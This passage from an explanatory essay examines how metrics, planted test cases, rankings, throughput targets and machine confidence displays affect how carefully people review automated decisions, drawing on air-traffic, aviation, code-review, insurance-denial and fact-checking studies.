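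Badea and colleagues point out that officers can't opt out of the method, that its artificial alarms may add to their stress, and that repeated fictional threats may make them less sensitive to real ones.

### Fictional flights in air traffic control

Badea and colleagues wanted to know whether a similar idea would help people who supervise automated air traffic control. Future systems may keep aircraft apart by themselves and leave the controller to watch for failures. The researchers added fictional aircraft for the controller to guide by hand, hoping this would keep her alert and her skills fresh.

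Sixteen volunteers from the aerospace faculty at Delft University of Technology took part, eight with fictional flights and eight without. Nine were master's students, five doctoral students and two academic staff. Most had used the simulator before, but most had no professional training as controllers.

For about 67 minutes, each participant watched a simulated sector of European airspace with around 11 real aircraft in it at any time. The scripted automation made seven errors. In each case, two aircraft came too close together, an aircraft left the sector at the wrong point, or an aircraft came too near restricted airspace. Participants knew these three types of error in advance. They had to report each error by clicking on the aircraft and typing a short description, and were told to avoid false reports.

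Participants in the fictional-flights group also had about two extra aircraft to steer at any time, shown in blue and with a different shape to set them apart from real traffic. The automation did not handle these aircraft, so participants had to prevent conflicts between them and the real ones. Then the automation failed completely, the fictional flights disappeared, and all participants had to steer the real traffic by hand for about 12 minutes.

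The researchers measured how quickly participants reported errors and responded to the failure alarm, how far aircraft strayed from the ideal heading under manual control, and how often participants clicked. Participants also completed a questionnaire about their concentration, attention and understanding of the situation.

Every participant caught all seven errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether fictional flights improve detection. The fictional flights also made no significant difference to reporting delays, responses to the alarm or manual control. Participants with fictional flights said they concentrated harder, but they rated the information on the screen as less helpful for understanding the situation, and some found the extra aircraft distracting.

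Five of the eight people with fictional flights made at least one false report, compared with one of the other eight. Badea and colleagues suggest that they noticed borderline events, such as aircraft turning late, because they were more engaged. In signal detection terms, though, more false alarms with the same number of hits is not an improvement. With groups this small, the difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.12).

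The clearest statistical difference was in how often people clicked. People with fictional flights clicked at about the same rate before and after the failure, while most of the others clicked much more once they had to take over. Badea and colleagues interpret this as a smoother transition to manual control. But the fictional flights required clicks before the failure, and the other group had almost nothing to click on until then, so the design would have produced much of this difference even if the fictional flights made nobody more alert.

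An earlier conference version, *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention in Highly Automated Air Traffic* by Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, claimed in its abstract that fictional flights improved supervisory performance. The 2025 article dropped this claim and reported no significant improvement or deterioration. It recommends repeating the study with professional controllers and over a longer period, so that boredom and loss of skill have time to develop.

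The experiment is valuable because its participants actually oversaw a machine, which is rare in this literature. But it is a weak test of planted cases as an employer would use them, because the fictional flights were a visibly labelled extra task, participants received no accuracy score, and their performance had no consequences at work.

### Whether people learn to spot the planted cases

A planted case measures ordinary attention only if the reviewer treats it like any other. She may recognise it because the library is small and the same claim returns, or because the patient's details look slightly out of date. Colleagues may also warn one another. She could then score perfectly on the planted claims while skimming the real ones. Real patients would also lose the benefit of the lower threshold calculated above, because she would expect only one error in 100 among the real claims and have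 no reason to lower her threshold for them.

Bergum and Lehr gave three groups of trainees extra signals that they had to respond to and could easily tell from the real ones. None of the groups caught significantly more real signals than trainees without extra signals, and these groups tended to catch slightly fewer.

At Delft, four of the eight participants with fictional flights treated them as seriously as real ones, and the other four gave them low priority. The second group was quicker to report the one time two real aircraft came too close together. With only four people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who know which cases are artificial will give them less attention, and that doing so may be sensible.

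In both experiments the researchers made the artificial cases recognisable from the start. The results therefore apply to people who can already spot planted cases, and don't show how quickly people learn to spot well-disguised ones. An employer could find out by comparing reviewers' catch rates on planted claims that have circulated for months with their catch rates on new ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers do much better on the old claims, they have probably learned those particular claims. An audit of real cases would be a further check.

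### Why rankings help in some workplaces and hurt in others

Employers often turn scores into a ranking, which shows the reviewer how she compares with her colleagues but adds no information about any one claim. The best-known experiments on rankings measured output in ordinary work, and their results conflict.

Song, Tucker and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Productivity Gap*, studied two hospital emergency departments where physicians already privately received figures comparing them with their colleagues. When one department made the figures public, its productivity rose by about 11% relative to the other, with no sign that the quality of care suffered. The researchers think productivity rose because physicians could now see which colleagues worked fastest and adopt their methods.

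*Rank Incentives* (Barankay, 2012) reports a three-year randomised experiment with more than 1,700 furniture salespeople, all of whom had been receiving their rank privately. They earned commission on their own sales, so rank did not affect their pay. When Barankay stopped telling some of them their rank, their sales rose by about 11%. Only the men's sales changed. The salespeople handled several brands, and those who ranked lower than they expected appear to have shifted effort to brands outside the ranking. Some of the 11% rise may therefore have come from effort moving back from those brands rather than from an increase in total effort.

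Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, paid participants in a laboratory experiment a flat wage, so a higher rank earned them nothing. Participants still worked harder on average when they learned how they ranked. But some also gave up money to inflate their own score or damage someone else's work.

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Song and colleagues compared showing performance figures publicly with showing them privately, so their result doesn't tell us whether physicians would do better with no comparison at all. Barankay compared telling salespeople their rank privately with not telling them. A salesperson who learned privately that he was in the bottom quarter couldn't see what the best sellers did differently, so the news could discourage him without teaching him anything.

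The studies also differ in what people could do about a bad rank. The physicians could copy a faster colleague, the salespeople could put their effort into another brand, and the laboratory participants could cheat. The gas-utility mechanics in Bernstein and Li's experiment could see their teammates' figures, as the physicians could, yet they mostly tried to avoid standing out. Sharing figures alone evidently doesn't guarantee that people will learn from the best performers.

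None of these experiments ranked people on how well they caught a machine's errors, so applying them to overseers takes some guesswork. A ranking by planted errors caught might help if the best reviewers explained what they look for, but it would also give them a reason to keep that knowledge to themselves. If reviewers were ranked by claims cleared, they could move up more easily by reading less. A leaderboard of who uses AI most wouldn't measure checking at all.

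Accuracy rankings also magnify the effect of luck. Suppose an insurer has 24 reviewers who each catch 80% of errors in the long run, and it plants 20 errors a month in each reviewer's queue. In a typical month, chance alone will separate the best and worst scores by about 35 percentage points. The lowest scorer may get a warning and the highest a bonus, though they are equally good. Narrowing the gap to about eight points would take 400 planted errors per reviewer, or 20 months at that rate.

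## What changes when the work being measured is supervision of a machine

Most people in the studies so far, such as the gas mechanics and the patent examiners, did the work that their figures counted. An overseer opens a case that already contains an answer and can finish it by accepting that answer, so the same throughput figure measures something different for her.

Suppose that before the insurer bought its AI system, it employed a claims examiner who decided every claim herself. Her screen showed the same throughput figures that the reviewer sees now.

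### Finishing a case with one click

The examiner needed six minutes for a careful decision, two of them spent typing the decision and the reason for it. If she had stopped reading and typed something plausible each time, she could have tripled her count. The reviewer needs two minutes to check a recommendation and two seconds to approve it, so she can clear about sixty times as many claims by skipping the check. These times are invented, but typing a decision will nearly always take longer than clicking to approve one.

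An examiner who didn't read the files would also have got many claims wrong, whereas a reviewer who doesn't read them is still right on 95 claims in 100, as Ann was. Reading all 100 files would take her more than three hours and could correct five claims at most. Rejecting a recommendation also takes longer than approving it, because she has to write her own decision and explain it. A pace figure therefore gives her a reason not to look for errors, and a further reason to approve a recommendation when she isn't sure it's wrong.

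The reviewer's manager will find it hard to tell whether she read the file. An examiner who skipped steps left traces, such as an empty box for reasons or a paragraph copied from another claim, and a supervisor could find them by opening a few files. The reviewer's approval consists of a claim number, her name, a time and the word "approved", whether she read forty pages or none. How long she had the file open is weak evidence, because she may have been answering email, and an experienced reviewer may need only fifteen seconds for a routine dental claim.

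### Who decides how many cases there are

An office of examiners can't issue more decisions than its staff can write. A machine can produce recommendations much faster than people can check them. The limit on proper review that Naito proposes, mentioned in the section on speed, is

$$V \times L \le C$$

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each one at the required depth, and C is the reviewing time available. With 480 minutes a day and two minutes per claim, the reviewer can check 240 claims. If the machine sends her 600, she has time to check only 40% of them properly. She can read 240 carefully and approve 360 unread, or spend 48 seconds on each. If she empties the queue, her screen will show 600 claims cleared in either case.

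The number of errors she catches may not reveal the problem either. Suppose she reads 240 claims a day carefully and approves the rest unread, and 5% of all recommendations are wrong. Under the detection law from the section on speed, she will catch about ten errors a day, as she did when the machine sent her only 240 claims. But escaped errors will rise from about two a day to about twenty.

Hiring more reviewers only delays overload if the volume of work keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the staff delays overload by 2.6 years. The argument is about institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An insurer's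 claims depend on how many patients it covers and how often they see a doctor, so its load need not grow like this. The condition itself applies to any office, but L is partly a judgement, so a manager who is short of staff can meet the condition on paper by deciding that a proper review takes thirty seconds.

### Why better machines make accuracy scores noisier

To find out how many errors a reviewer lets through, an insurer can have experts re-examine a sample of her finished claims. Suppose that 1% of the claims Dora clears contain an escaped error, and 3% of the claims Emil clears do. The experts audit 100 random claims from each. The chance of finding exactly k errors in a sample of 100 is

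$$P(k) = \binom{100}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{100-k}$$

where p is the reviewer's long-run rate of escaped errors.

| Escaped errors found in 100 audited cases | Dora (1%) | Emil (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 23% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% |

Emil lets through three times as many errors as Dora, but in 9% of such audits he will get the better score, and in another 13% they will tie. Even a typical result, one error for Dora and three for Emil, is no real evidence of a difference (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.62). For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, the experts would have to audit about 770 claims from each reviewer, which would take about 128 hours per reviewer at ten minutes per claim.

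The trouble arises because the errors are rare. If the rates were 10% and 30%, as they might be for two beginners deciding claims by hand, an audit of 100 cases would put them in the wrong order or tie them less than once in a thousand times. Improving the machine makes the problem worse. Dora catches 80% of the machine's errors and Emil catches 40%, so when the machine errs on 5% of claims, their rates of escaped errors are 1% and 3%. If the vendor reduces the machine's errors to 1% of claims and both reviewers stay as good as they were, those rates drop to 0.2% and 0.6%. The experts will then find no errors for either reviewer in about 45% of audits.

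The speed score doesn't have this problem, because the software times every claim rather than a sample. If it reports that Emil averaged 41 seconds last month and Dora 52, those are their actual averages. The comparison may still be unfair, since Dora may have had harder claims. But a manager who has to justify a bonus or a warning will find an exact number easier to defend than a score that could be due to luck, so she may end up judging reviewers by speed even if she cares more about accuracy.

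### What reliable automation does to checking

All this concerns what the reviewer could do without being caught. Experiments on automation show that people check less when a machine helps them, even when nobody is counting how many cases they handle.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simulated flight task. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button at each of 100 events, when a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

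Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen.

Even so, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for students who worked alone. An employer who cared about the total would be right to keep the aid. But a manager who used the total to judge how carefully people were monitoring would wrongly conclude that the aid had made them more attentive. The manager would have to look separately at the cases the aid got wrong to see that it had made them less attentive.

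Overestimating the aid can't explain these errors, because the students underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still relied on it to decide when to look.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested what makes people stop monitoring an automated system. Participants steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine-fault detector at the same time. The detector's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with the constant detector caught about a third of its failures, while those with the changing one caught about four fifths. But when monitoring the detector was their only task, participants were good at catching its failures whether or not its reliability changed.

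This suggests that a steady machine is most dangerous when something else competes for the overseer's attention. A throughput figure could compete for it, because each extra minute spent on one claim delays the next. Neither experiment showed participants a throughput figure, so this connection is a guess.

### What the overseer has to answer for

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) comes closest to testing whether it matters which figure a manager cares about. In a similar flight task, different groups of students were accountable for overall performance, accurate responses, fast responses, good steering or nothing. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy made students less prone to automation bias, but accountability for speed or steering did not.

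An insurer that holds reviewers accountable for their pace therefore shouldn't expect them to become more careful in general. The study is only indirect evidence about dashboards, because the students expected to justify their performance to a researcher and saw no running score.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a compatible result from an experiment in which 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

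Results for professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, holding them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar association for students. The association may exist simply because careful people feel more accountable. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable. A doctor who reviews claims for a living is probably more like the pilots than the students.

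There is little evidence on this question. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation, though the search missed the pilot experiment. Wilkins then had 40 people play a simulation in which they shared resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in their scores and in how much they shared, though no authority figure was present. This matters for offices, where supervisors rarely watch people work. But Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, and a dashboard would have to affect behaviour for years.

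### A target for merged code

A software company provides the best field evidence on what happens to human review when an employer sets a throughput target and AI produces most of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before the author merges it. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

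The target therefore counted what authors merged, not what reviewers checked, and the study doesn't report any throughput target for reviewing. The reviewers were developers too, so reviewing a colleague's code left them less time to raise their own count. This could have discouraged careful review, but the study did not test whether it did.

By April 2026 active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

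| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. Roughly nine times as many as before received no human review.

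In Naito's terms, V had tripled and C had grown by half, assuming each reviewer had as many hours as before. For humans to keep reviewing every pull request, they would have had to spend about half as long on each. But the median pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so a proper review probably took longer than before.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code, since a sound change may need no comment. Neither He and colleagues nor a manager at the company with the same records could tell careful silent approvals from careless ones.

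Waiting times for all merged pull requests would also have misled anyone who looked only at the overall figure. The slowest tenth took at least 66 hours at the worst point in 2025, and this figure then improved because fewer changes went through careful human review. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

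The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but these measures can miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have caught, in which case the company lost human review without losing much protection.

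Developers don't appear to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Pull requests grew, and the share with ten changed lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues therefore find little sign that developers gamed the metric, though they can't say how much the added code was worth.

The target's effect on reviewing is harder to establish. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the review figures are trends at one company with no comparison group. Output rose by only about 10% when the company announced the target and grew much more as individual developers used AI. The same problem might therefore have arisen if developers had adopted AI without a target. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval, so part of the fall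 in human review resulted from company policy, not from reviewers taking shortcuts.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers were not especially lenient with AI. After the target, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The AI label was not assigned at random, though, and AI may have written the more complicated changes. Still, human review seems to have thinned more because of the number of changes than because of how reviewers treated AI's work.

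### Medical directors at Cigna

The insurer Cigna designed its review process so that doctors could approve denials in almost no time. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, another news organisation, reported in 2023 on a Cigna system called PXDX. Its software checked whether Cigna accepted a test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis, and flagged mismatches for denial. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

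Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the files. One doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Each month the medical directors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases. One of them denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. ProPublica cites court testimony that a medical director in a case involving another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows about twelve minutes per case in an ordinary working year.

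The scorecard probably wasn't the main reason for the speed. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials, and that reviewing each one would mean hiring many more medical directors. Even at one minute each, reviewing 300,000 claims would take 5,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for sixteen doctors. A doctor who ignored the scorecard and read every file would still have fallen far behind.

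Errors also came to light slowly, if at all. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. If that held for wrong denials, and every appeal succeeded, 1,000 wrong denials would lead to 50 reversals. In one appeal, over a $350 vitamin D test, an outside doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test. An accuracy score based on appeals would have missed most of a doctor's errors and counted the rest too late for the doctor to learn from them.

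Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment.

A second investigation, in 2024, concerned cases that nurses had prepared for denial, so it is evidence about approving other people's work, not about overseeing a machine. According to the version PNHP republished, Cigna shared a spreadsheet with more than 70 doctors, who could compare their case counts with those of their peers. Debby Day, a former medical director, and two others said they took it to mean that the company valued speed.

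Day said that the quickest way to finish a case was to accept the nurse's denial, and that some colleagues did so. She resisted because she had found mistakes in the files. Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna* describes a recorded call in which her manager told her that nobody was asking her not to do quality work, but that "we need to get your productivity up". The blog post *Click and close* quotes another former Cigna doctor from the investigation, who said that denying a claim was far quicker than approving it because the nurses supplied wording to justify the denial. This doctor said that an overworked doctor sometimes had to "accept the nurse and click and close".

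Cigna called Day disgruntled and said that its policies did not encourage denials and that doctors' pay did not depend on how quickly they handled cases. It also objected to the name "productivity dashboard", although one of Day's managers had used it in a written evaluation. The two investigations show that accepting a ready-made answer can be the fastest way to clear a queue, whether a machine or a nurse prepared it, but neither compared the doctors' errors with and without the figures.

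### Time limits for people who rate AI answers

Some companies pay people to judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate and safe. In September 2025 the Guardian reported on raters who worked on Google's AI products through a contractor, GlobalLogic. One rater said she was at first given about 30 minutes for each task, but later had only 15 minutes to read, fact-check and rate answers of around 500 words. She worried about the quality of her ratings, but the report did not measure whether ratings got worse.

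Google replied that its suppliers employ the raters. It said the raters' scores are one of many signals it combines to measure how well its systems work, and don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a careless rating would make that measurement less accurate but wouldn't let a particular wrong answer reach a user.

A time limit on each task is stricter than a limit on average time. Unlike the claims reviewer, who can use time saved on easy claims for hard ones, a rater with fifteen minutes per answer can't carry time over. The rater is therefore most likely to run out of time on the answers that most need checking.

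## How the machine's confidence on a single case changes effort

A confidence figure is supposed to help an overseer decide which cases deserve more of her time, if she can move time between them. The claims reviewer would glance at a recommendation marked 99% and spend several minutes on one marked 60%. She would then catch more errors in the same working day.

The detection law from the section on speed gives an idea of how much her time should vary. Suppose the machine is wrong on a share p of the claims at some confidence level, an escaped error costs as much as L minutes of work, and κ is the mean time the reviewer needs to find an error. Spending t minutes on a claim then has an expected cost of t + pLe^(−t/κ), which is lowest at

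$$t^* = \kappa \ln\frac{pL}{\kappa}$$

If κ is one minute and L is 100 minutes, she should spend 3.9 minutes on a claim marked 50%, 2.3 minutes on one marked 90% and 0.7 minutes on one marked 98%. She shouldn't open the file for a claim marked 99% or above. If she follows this rule, about one claim in 100 will contain an error she missed at each confidence level where she checks.

The rule assumes that the figures are calibrated and that errors are equally hard to find at every confidence level. In experiments, people spend less time on cases where the machine is confident, but they don't always spend more where it is unsure, and they often misjudge how far to trust what they have found.

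### Fact-checkers who saw the machine's confidence

The most detailed evidence comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026). In July 2024 the researchers asked 1,501 US adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements from a pool in which about 65% were true. The screen showed the statement, the machine's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own estimate. Participants learned the right answer after each statement.

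The machine was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, without internet access. The researchers calibrated the displayed figures by correcting the machine's raw figures against its record, and they told participants that the figures were calibrated. Each figure is the probability that a statement is true, so 24% means the machine is 76% confident that the statement is false. Its confidence is highest at either end of the scale and lowest at 50%.

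Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning $20. Speed earned no bonus, but the number of statements was fixed, so anyone who hurried finished sooner.

Agarwal and colleagues measured effort by how long participants spent on each statement (46.8 seconds on average), whether they clicked the Google link (36% of statements) and whether they said they had used an outside source (64%). Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the displayed figure was 100% than when it was 50%, and the other two measures showed a similar pattern.

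This was a sensible response to the pay. Even a perfect search adds less than 2 cents to the expected payment for a correct answer when the machine's confidence is 95%, but it can add 17.5 cents when the confidence is 50%.

The display may not account for the whole 40%, because the statements on which the machine was confident also seem to have been slightly easier for people. A second stage, with 2,000 new participants in September 2024, allows a better comparison because each participant judged some statements with the machine's figure and others knowing only what share of all statements were true.

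| Machine's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people saw it | Change in use of outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7 percentage points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 seconds | −3 percentage points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −11 percentage points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6 percentage points |

Seeing the figure led participants to put less effort into statements where the machine was confident, but no more into those where it was unsure. The one-second fall in the middle range is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that participants spent the time they saved on the uncertain statements. They had little reason to, since they could keep that time for themselves, whereas a reviewer with a fixed working day might use it differently.

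The average effect is also less certain than it appears in the table. On the statements each participant judged first, before seeing any other kind of display, showing the figure made almost no difference to how long they took. That comparison uses only a fifth of the data, and its standard error of 2.4 seconds is too large to rule out a fall of 3.7 seconds. An experiment with recruiters, covered in the next section, found a much larger drop in effort.

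### Where people did better and worse than the machine

To judge how the display affected decisions, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated figure of x. Someone who always copied the machine would be right with probability x when x is above one half, and 1 − x when it is below.

| Displayed probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from copying the machine | Accuracy of participants, V(x) |
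|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants were more accurate than the machine when its confidence figure was between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have done better by copying it. Over all statements, they were right 73.5% of the time and the machine 73.3%. An employer who compared only those averages would conclude that people added nothing, but they raised accuracy on the uncertain statements and lowered it on the others.

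V(x) counts every mistake equally, so it has the same weakness as the accuracy scores in the first section. Of 100 statements on which the machine is 81% confident, someone who copies it gets 81 right. A participant who catches 9 of the machine's 19 errors but wrongly overrules it 11 times gets only 79 right. But if missing an error is twice as bad as wrongly overruling the machine, the participant's mistakes add up to 31 units of harm and the copier's to 38. An insurer that cares most about wrong denials therefore shouldn't take the curve as proof that people are useless where the machine is confident.

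### Why people checked less but still overruled the machine too often

Participants relied on the machine enough to skip the search but not enough to accept its answer, because these are separate decisions. A participant first decides how long to look, and later how much weight to give what she found. She can spend ten seconds on a statement because the machine's confidence is high, notice something that seems wrong, and treat that hunch as though it came from a thorough search.

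Agarwal and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in the probabilities participants reported. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. The overconfidence was worst among participants who had not used an outside source.

A simple model separates the weight people give to the machine from the weight they give to their own evidence. Let x be the machine's probability that the statement is true, s the probability suggested by the participant's own evidence, and p her final answer. The estimate for the fact-checkers was

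$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.8\,\log\frac{x}{1-x} + 1.6\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Both weights should be 1 if true and false statements are equally common and the two sources err independently. Suppose the machine gives an 80% chance that a statement is true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the participant's own evidence favours "false" by 3 to 1. The correct odds are 4 to 3 in favour of "true", or 57%. If she gives the machine's estimate a weight of 0.8 and her own evidence a weight of 1.6, she arrives at 34% and calls the statement false.

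In a more detailed version of this analysis, correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the weight they gave the machine by only 0.1. The lost effort seems to have mattered less. When people saw the machine's probability, the share of statements they would have got right from their own evidence alone fell by 2.7 points if that probability was below 25%, and barely changed otherwise. These estimates assume that all participants combined the two sources in the same way, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

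Professionals may overrule the machine for a different reason. In a 2023 study of radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues estimated weights of 0.26 for the machine and 0.87 for the doctor's own reading. With these weights, a doctor in the example above would arrive at 36%, close to the fact-checker's answer, but mainly because she discounted the machine. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice. If so, an insurer's doctors might need to see the machine's record, while its newly hired reviewers might benefit more from seeing their own records.

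### Whether the machine's confidence changes people's own

A confidence figure might also affect how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested this with 270 people who used details such as age, occupation and education to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI system that showed its confidence, and 40 more alone, and said how confident they were in each of their own predictions. In the middle stage they did so before seeing the AI system's answer for that case, so any change had to come from the figures they had seen on earlier cases.

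In the middle stage, the machine was right 80% of the time and displayed an average confidence of about 80%. Participants' average confidence moved closer to the machine's when they worked with it. In the final stage, their confidence moved partway back but was still closer to that level than at the start. Their accuracy without the machine's help stayed at about 64%.

Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the machine, so moving towards its level of confidence made their calibration worse. At first, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but there was no significant relationship in the two later stages. A manager who asked reviewers how sure they were in order to assign hard cases to the right person would then learn less from their answers.

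When participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, their confidence moved less towards the machine's, and by the final stage it was no longer significantly closer than at the start. Such feedback would therefore be a natural remedy in an office, if an employer could give it quickly enough.

The experiment had no group that completed all three stages without seeing the machine's confidence. Participants might have grown more confident through practice alone, which would also have brought most of them closer to 80%. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the machine became less confident. That is some evidence against the practice explanation, but people who report unusually high confidence once often report lower confidence the next time.

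Li and colleagues didn't measure time or effort. Their result might help explain why the fact-checkers trusted their own evidence too much. But the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement, and this kind of feedback weakened the effect Li and colleagues found.

### Exact figures, three levels or no figure

People helped on some statements and did harm on others, so an employer could let the machine decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to predict which ways of dividing the work would do best, then tested five of them in the second stage. Each participant judged eight statements under each one.

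| What people saw | Statements the machine decided alone | Accuracy over all statements | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | None | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| One of three levels | None | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| No figure for the statement | None | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| Exact figure | Those where it was confident | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| No figure for the statement | Those where it was confident | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |

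The times in the last two rows are averages over all statements, with the machine's own decisions counted as zero human time. The machine alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements.

When people had to decide every case, showing them the confidence figure raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, even though they spent four fewer seconds checking each statement. Hiding the figure to make people work harder would have led to more mistakes.

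Accuracy was highest when people received only the statements the machine was uncertain about. Also showing them the machine's exact confidence in those statements made no significant difference to accuracy. A confidence figure near 50% is little help in judging whether a statement is true, so it added almost nothing to people's own search.

The three-level display showed people a 24%, 57% or 81% chance that the statement was true. These were the averages for statements on which the machine's figure was below 40%, between 40% and 68%, or above 68%. This simpler display did as well as the exact figure and left effort almost unchanged.

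The shape of V(x) explains why. When a display merges several figures into one, people respond to the average. If a display replaced equal numbers of 24% and 81% figures with their average of about 52%, accuracy on those statements would drop from 76% to about 63%, because V(x) dips in the middle. But V(x) is close to a straight line within each of the three ranges, so merging figures within a range loses almost no accuracy.

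This calculation assumes that people respond to the probability a display conveys and not to its wording. It predicted the accuracy of all the arrangements to within about two percentage points, and was furthest off when people had no figure for the statement. Participants in the three-level condition still saw percentages, so the result doesn't show how they would react to red, yellow and green lights. They might be more likely to stop reading when they see green than when they see 81%.

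Other tasks may call for an even coarser display. Agarwal and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which people did better with a two-level signal, in effect a recommendation, than with the exact figure. The participants had no relevant information that the machine lacked, so they gained by following it more often. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-level signal would also make their own fact-checkers agree with the machine most often, but would not produce the most correct answers. An employer who chose the display with the fewest overrides would therefore choose the wrong one for fact-checking.

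GPT-4o is now an old model, so in the 2026 revision Agarwal and colleagues combined the V(x) curve from 2024 with confidence figures from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search. Sol alone classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The predicted accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw Sol's confidence figures and decided every case. The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be 86.7% accurate, 0.3 percentage points better than Sol alone.

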